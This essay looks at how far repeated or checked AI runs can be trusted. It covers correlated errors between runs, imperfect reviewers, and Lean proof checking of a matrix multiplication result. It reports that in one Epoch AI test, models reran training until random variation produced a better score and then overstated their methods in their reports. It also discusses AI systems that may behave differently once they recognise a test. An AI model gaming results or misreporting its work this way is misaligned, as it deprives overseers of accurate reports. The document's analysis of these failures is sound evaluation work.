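Pairing models from different families is a common way to look for independent mistakes. For one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

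The benefit is small because the correlation term accounts for only about half of false agreement. Rates for individual pairs of models varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. Measuring how often a second model shares the first one's mistakes is therefore a better way to choose it than checking who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues then trained detectors to pick out likely shared mistakes among the claims that both probes accepted. They measured how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen shared mistake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct agreement. Guessing would score 0.5. Their best detectors averaged 0.82 on the kind of data they were trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. That type of detector did worse than guessing in about one in six tests on new data.

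On a set of simple factual statements, reviewing the tenth of accepted claims that the detector rated most suspicious found 78% of the shared mistakes when the detector had trained on similar statements, and 38% when it had trained on other datasets. The 38% figure is more relevant to open questions, because there are no labelled examples of questions that nobody has answered.

A simpler method ranks the accepted claims by how close either probe came to rejecting them. This scored 0.77 for one type of probe, better than the trained detector's 0.73, and 0.71 for the other. The more accurate type of probe was best at finding the less accurate type's shared mistakes, with a score of 0.90. This result is encouraging for supervising weak models, but less so for frontier research, where no stronger model may be available.

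All these figures come from publicly downloadable models that answered in a single word, without reasoning first. Newer systems that reason at length may have quite different error rates, but the argument about flips applies to them too because it doesn't depend on the model.

### Success rates by kind of task

If the answers can't show how hard a question is, the system's record on similar tasks may help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do in the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Both estimates cover August to mid-October 2026.

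If needing help counts as failure, the average difficulty was 0.21 for monitoring and 0.75 for this code. A person noticed these failures and stepped in, so they may poorly predict how often an agent finishes with a wrong result that nobody notices.

Like any average error rate, a class average doesn't show how difficulty varies within the class, so it fits very different joint failure rates:

| Kind of task | One run fails | Both fail, if all tasks are equally hard | Both fail, if runs always fail on the same tasks |
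|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 21% | 4% | 21% |
| Writing code to run models | 75% | 56% | 75% |

For monitoring, the joint failure rate could be anywhere within a fivefold range. The range is much narrower for writing code, because two runs that each fail most of the time must often fail together. A class's average failure rate is therefore most useful for judging redundancy when the class is hard.

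Splitting tasks into classes also gives a better estimate of joint failure than the product rule alone. Suppose a researcher's work is half monitoring and half code of this kind. The overall failure rate is 48%, so the product rule gives a joint failure rate of 23%. Squaring each class's rate and then averaging gives 30%. Any variation within the classes raises the true rate further, up to 48%. Class averages therefore give a lower limit on how often two runs fail together, even if nobody has measured the difficulty of individual tasks.

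The length of a task seems to be a weaker guide to its difficulty than the kind of work involved. In October, agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. This gap of 11 percentage points is much smaller than the 54-point gap between monitoring and writing code, although a comparison with much longer tasks might show a larger difference.

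These figures can go out of date quickly. In March, the success rates for the same two lengths were 23% and 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. For the same reason, the tasks that researchers still do themselves may be harder than those in the estimates.

Average partial scores can also hide variation between tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65% on average. A model could reach that score by doing about two thirds of every task well, or by doing about two thirds of the tasks perfectly and failing the rest completely.

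### Attempts at whole research projects

Only a few tests have used harder research tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The human technique uses a model's own earlier mistakes to train it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper that introduced it, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

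Both AI models therefore failed if success means matching the human technique, but two failures on one task can't distinguish a difficulty of 0.6 from one of 0.99. The experiment is more useful as a warning that failure can look like success. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their reports made their methods seem newer and more effective than they were. Someone who read only the reports could have concluded that the problem was easy enough for two different systems to solve.

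The paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human technique, but neither model fully matched the original result. So at least part of the difficulty was in carrying out the idea rather than finding it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The graders gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. GPT-5.6 Sol then attempted one of the questions with different software and failed in similar ways.

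These questions appear to have been hard for both systems, but there were only three attempts. Even if all three had been runs of one system on one question, three failures would be compatible with a difficulty as low as 0.37, at 95% confidence.

The difficulty also varied greatly within each project. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. But they judged the results badly and gave up promising ideas after small tests. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed. The projects would have looked easy if only the engineering had been graded.

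Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so they correctly expected failure to be more likely. Ten of the twelve also correctly expected the agent to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. The respondents knew how the agent worked but not which questions it would receive. Their forecasts suggest that experts can sometimes tell that a project will be hard for an AI system and still be wrong about which part will be hard.

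The agents' reviews might be another warning sign. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

### Problems that are solved but unpublished

Questions with unpublished answers offer a way to measure difficulty near the frontier, because somebody knows the answer but an AI system can't have seen it in training and can't find it online. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten such questions from their own mathematical research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. In *First Proof Second Batch*, a more formal test, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and had expert referees grade the proofs without knowing which system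 wrote them.

At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. No system did so for the other three, which gives an all-wrong rate of 30%. With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. On one of those three, a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

Each system attempted each problem only once, so the results can't be used to estimate how difficult any problem is for any one system. That would require repeated runs, and grading the solutions takes a lot of work. For the 39 solutions in the test, the organisers recruited 30 referees and obtained at least two reports on each solution. Running one system 20 times on every problem would produce 200 solutions and require at least 400 reports.

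The referees' reports suggest some signs of difficulty a researcher could look for in advance. The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published for a similar one. The systems also tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a vague appeal to "standard arguments". A briefly explained step in an otherwise careful derivation may therefore be the one that most needs checking, if the reader knows enough to notice it.

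Contributors first tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the ten that the organisers chose for the test. This selection makes the set harder for AI systems than a random sample of recently solved problems, and it affects what the results mean for open questions.

But people had already solved every problem in the set, so it is easier than a set of open problems. The earlier example shows how large this effect might be. In it, mathematicians fail on 50% of the questions that are easy for an AI system and 80% of those that are hard for it. If 10% of all questions are hard for the system, only 4% of those the mathematicians solve are hard, compared with 15% of those they don't. Two runs of the system would fail together on 2.8% of the solved questions and 9.7% of the unsolved ones. Using the joint failure rate on solved questions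 to estimate the rate on open ones would therefore give a figure about 3.5 times too low.

The format also favours the systems, because every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. An open question may need a much longer proof or a concept that nobody has invented yet, and an open conjecture may be false. Abouzaid and colleagues add that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important in mathematics as proving things, but that they know of no concrete way to test AI systems on it.

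Testing systems on open questions would avoid the bias towards problems that people can solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes this approach, using a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians. Random sampling also prevents developers from reporting only their successes. But open questions have no answer key, so a proof counts as a success only after a person or program has checked it.

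## When does checking do better than deriving again?

A researcher who can tell a right answer from a wrong one needs only one correct run, however many others are wrong. A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer without deriving it again. On a hard question, even a mediocre checker can be more useful than a second derivation.

### One correct run is enough

If the checker never makes a mistake, N runs fail only if all of them are wrong, which has probability θᴺ. Compare that with a majority vote, counting every wrong answer against it:

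| Difficulty θ | 10 runs all wrong | 20 runs all wrong | Majority of 21 runs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | one in a million | 50% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the difficulty θ is below 1, more runs always raise the chance of at least one correct answer, but the number needed rises steeply as θ approaches 1. A 95% chance takes about 3/(1 − θ) runs, which is about 300 when θ is 0.99 and 3,000 when θ is 0.999.

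If a question has a difficulty of exactly 1, every run fails, and an average can hide such questions. Suppose half of a set of hard questions have a difficulty of 0.6 and the other half a difficulty of 1. The average is 0.8. If every question had that difficulty, ten runs would all fail 11% of the time. In this set they all fail 50% of the time, nearly always on the half with a difficulty of 1. In general, the rate at which all runs fail is E[θᴺ], where θ is a question's difficulty and N is the number of runs. As N grows, this rate falls only to the share of questions that the system never gets right.

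### Checkers that make mistakes

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction c of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by c/f. Agreement with a second run multiplies the same odds by (1 − θ)/(sθ), where s is the matching rate. So checking is the better evidence if

c/f > (1 − θ)/(sθ).

The right-hand side shrinks as the question gets harder, because a second run is less and less likely to be right itself. Here is a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, next to agreement between two runs with s = 0.5:

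| Difficulty θ | One run is right | Right, if the checker accepts it | Right, if a second run agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 69% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |

Deriving again is slightly better on the easy question. The checker is better on every question with a difficulty above 0.18.

Sampling until an imperfect checker accepts an answer increases the risk of accepting a wrong one. On a question with a difficulty of 1, every answer is wrong, including any the checker accepts. If this checker judges each answer independently, it will accept at least one of 20 wrong answers 88% of the time. A researcher who stopped after one rejected answer would have no result, which is better than a false one.

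### Errors that reviewers also miss

The table assumes that the checker is as good on hard questions as on easy ones, which is probably not true of a human or AI reviewer. Some errors are much more likely than others to go unnoticed, as in the model of fault-finding methods by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues.

Suppose a set of derivations contains equal numbers of ordinary and subtle errors, and a reviewer misses 10% of the ordinary ones and 90% of the subtle ones. One review misses half the errors. Two separate reviews of the same kind both miss 41%, where the product rule would give 25%. Ten reviews all miss 17%, nearly all of them subtle, where the product rule would give about 0.1%.

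A reviewer can also have trouble with the same questions as the system that wrote the derivation. Let φ(x) be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer to question x. If the run and the checker make their mistakes independently once the question is fixed, a wrong answer gets through with probability

E[θφ] = E[θ]E[φ] + Cov(θ, φ).

This is the formula for two different methods, with a checker in place of the second. The system that fails on 2% of easy questions and 80% of the hard tenth might have a reviewer that accepts 5% of wrong answers to easy questions and 75% of wrong answers to hard ones. In a test with errors planted evenly across the questions, this reviewer would miss 12% of them. But it would miss 62% of the system's own errors, because most of those are on hard questions. Wrong answers would get through on 6.1% of questions, about five times the 1.2% that the product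 rule gives.

Two AI systems trained on similar texts may be related in this way, because a false step that seems plausible to the one writing a proof may also seem plausible to the one reading it. Checks that use a different method, such as putting numbers into a formula, should be less prone to this problem.

### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities is safe for one kind of checker, one simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, reached this result by considering the Sizewell B reactor, which either of two protection systems can shut down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it may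 have no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it would never fail from a design fault, however long it was in use. Let p_A be the probability that the complicated channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. If B is perfect, the pair can't fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. Then

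P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

No covariance term appears because p_B is the probability that B contains a fault, which is a property of the whole channel and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. A's failure on a particular demand is evidence that the demand is hard, but if p_B is known, that failure doesn't change the probability that B has a fault.

The same result follows from the difficulty functions. B can fail on demand x only if it is imperfect, so θ_B(x) is at most p_B for every x. Replacing θ_B(x) with p_B in E[θ_Aθ_B] gives the upper bound p_B × E[θ_A].

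Suppose A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect. The pair then fails at most once in 100,000 demands, averaged over the possible versions of B. If 1% were instead B's failure rate, the pair might fail as often as once in 1,000 demands, because B's failures could include all of A's. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, say the bound applies in special cases where channel B is simple enough for perfection to be possible; these don't include an AI reviewer that is known to miss errors.

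### Doubt about the numbers

The bound takes p_A and p_B as known. In practice people have to estimate them, and the same doubt can affect both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of assessors who see A fail in testing and begin to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements. If the developers didn't, B may be wrong too.

Suppose the assessors think it 90% likely that the developers understood the requirements, in which case p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01. Otherwise p_A = 0.1 and p_B = 0.5. The averages are 0.0109 and 0.059, and their product is about 0.0006. Averaging the product over the two possibilities gives about 0.005, roughly eight times as much. The difference is again a covariance, here between the assessors' beliefs about p_A and p_B.

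Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and to assume that the system is then certain to fail. With P_A and P_B as the assessors' average estimates, the failure probability is at most about

C + P_A × P_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value of C, based on the limits British assessors place on such claims. With P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the total is two in 100,000. Making channel B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect would only roughly halve that total, because C would still be 10⁻⁵.

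They also argue that hard demands give no reason to link the two beliefs, since A fails on particular demands, while perfection is a property of B as a whole. This is convincing if a computer has checked a proof that B is correct, but less so if the case for B rests on its designers' care, because a demand hard enough to make A fail may also have led them to make a mistake.

### Formal proof checkers

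In mathematics, the simple channel can be a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes the proof in Lean's formal language, and a comparatively small program, the *kernel*, checks whether every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A hard theorem may need a very long proof, but the kernel applies the same rules to each step, so its reliability doesn't have to fall as θ rises, the way a reviewer's tends to.

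A wrong run gets through only if the kernel has a fault that lets it, so by Littlewood and Rushby's argument the probability that a single run is wrong and gets through is at most θ × p_B, where p_B is now the probability that the kernel would accept at least one false proof. Among thousands of runs, some will almost certainly be wrong, and if the kernel has a fault, it may let one of them through. The bound on the probability that at least one wrong run gets through is therefore p_B.

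A second kernel can reduce this risk. Lean's Comparator tool, which compares a finished proof with a statement kept in a separate file, can also run another kernel called nanoda. The two kernels are a pair of versions and could share a mistake, but a false proof would pass only if both accepted it.

The larger remaining risk is usually that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. A theorem about every even prime greater than 2 is true whatever its conclusion, because there are no such primes. If a similar slip makes a research statement trivial, every run can prove it, and any number of kernels will accept the proofs. Littlewood and Rushby don't equate having a valid proof with being perfect, because a proof is relative to a specification that may be flawed. In their formula, a flawed statement belongs to C.

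Somebody therefore has to read the statement, but that is far less work than reading the proof. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 prominent problems from the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. The main result was marked as formalised for 19 of these problems. Xie's table records that the formal statement matches the claim for 17 of the 19, and the inspection was partial for the other two.

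AI systems did the first round of reading for that survey, and Xie then reviewed the statements and corrected some mathematical details. Judging whether a definition captures an idea is a fallible check with its own difficulty function, but people can concentrate their effort on a page or two.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication were confirmed in several ways within two months. The exponent ω is the smallest power such that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations. The ordinary method takes n³. Decades of work had lowered the known upper limit on ω to about 2.37. In a preprint dated 2 October 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4.

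Outside researchers soon re-proved OpenAI's 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the proof from the complex numbers to every *field* (a number system with the usual arithmetic, including division). Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, found a more direct proof, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gives a version for the integers. OpenAI's proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied explicit algorithms.

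These re-proofs were not separate runs in the models' sense, because everyone had read OpenAI's proof and knew the answer. Their agreement on 9/4 therefore adds little evidence. Pass started from one of OpenAI's lemmas and explored the problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The re-proofs are valuable because people had to make each step work in their own terms, and some replaced whole parts of the argument. An error in the original version of those parts could no longer invalidate the result.

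The shared starting point is also short enough to check by hand. In Pass's version, the task is to multiply one polynomial A(z) by each of P₁, …, P_{c+1} while doing only c multiplications. Form the differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, multiply each by A, shift the j-th product by zʲ⁻¹ and add them up. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving

AP₁ − z^c AP_{c+1}.

If c is large enough, these two products don't overlap, so AP₁ can be read off directly and the others follow one by one. There is also a gap between the two, and Pass uses a method from OpenAI's lemma to fit part of one more product into it. That makes c + 2 outputs from c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the trick in many variables gives an algorithm with any exponent above

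(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 100 this is 2.26, and it approaches (3/2) × (3/2) = 9/4 as c grows. Running the algorithm is not a useful test, because its hidden constants are enormous.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. A faster method can be written down and inspected, but no example can confirm a lower bound, because it concerns every possible algorithm. Amanov and colleagues had already shown that the ingredients of the October proof can't go below 9/4, though a different method might have. The formal proof matters much more for the lower bound. The preprint has 111 pages and draws on companion papers, whose mistakes it could inherit. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the Lean version itself proves the parts it needs from those papers.

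The formal statement is readable. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes it as covering programs that add, subtract and multiply, counting each operation as one. The statement leaves out division, which the preprint allows, and the preprint's exact bound for each matrix size. Neither omission casts much doubt on the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change it over infinite fields.

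In early December, Go Check Yourself, a site that audits such proofs, rebuilt the 592 Lean files from the published source. Two separate kernels accepted the proof, which had no unproved placeholders and used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Repeating a formal check guards against a faulty build or an undeclared assumption, but it can't reveal a badly chosen definition, because the rebuilt proof uses the same definitions.

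Two outside mathematicians who read the proof noticed that one step implies a new result about *element distinctness*, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. No kernel would have reported this. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI had realised it. The Lean proof covered only a special kind of network, so *Go Check Yourself* formalised the translation to ordinary circuits. It also constructed a circuit that solves the problem, to show that the theorem is not true merely because no such circuit exists.

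Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now presumes that any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless something indicates otherwise, because the companies have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean proofs. Aaronson also thinks understanding the solutions may take years. The presumption is reasonable for formalised results. Extending it to unformalised results assumes they are no harder to get right, but results that are hard to formalise may well be harder to check informally too. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports errors in three of the October papers. By Maier's account, OpenAI withdrew three unformalised algebraic geometry papers that month after someone found a sign error.

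### Experiments and safety arguments

Most research has no equivalent of a kernel. Suppose an AI system lies less often in tests after a new kind of training. Another researcher can rerun the code and recompute the statistics almost mechanically. These checks would have caught the models in Epoch AI's test that repeated a training run until chance produced a better score. But they wouldn't show whether the system lies less because it has become more honest or because it has learned to recognise a test.

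Asking five more runs to interpret the same data won't settle which explanation is right, since all five may favour the same one. A new experiment might settle it if the two explanations predict different results. For example, researchers could compare how the system behaves in tests it recognises with how it behaves in tests it mistakes for ordinary use. Designing that experiment also takes judgement, and if the designer has overlooked a third explanation, the result may fit that one too.

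An informal argument that a system is safe is harder still to check. Someone could formalise it, and Lean could then confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. But one premise might be that the system will behave after release as it does in tests, and Lean cannot check that. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the premises are wrong and an independent 30% chance that the reasoning is. The argument fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. A perfect check of the reasoning lowers that to 20%, the chance that the premises are wrong. In the matrix case, the corresponding risk is that a short definition fails to describe matrix multiplication, and many people can read the definition and judge whether it does.

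Without formal tools, the reviewer is usually a person or another AI system. If a reviewer accepts 90% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones, its approval raises the chance that an argument is sound from 20% to only 24%. A laboratory could measure these two rates by giving the reviewer arguments known to be sound or flawed. The flaws would have to resemble those that AI systems make on hard questions, because a reviewer that catches most planted errors can still miss most natural ones.
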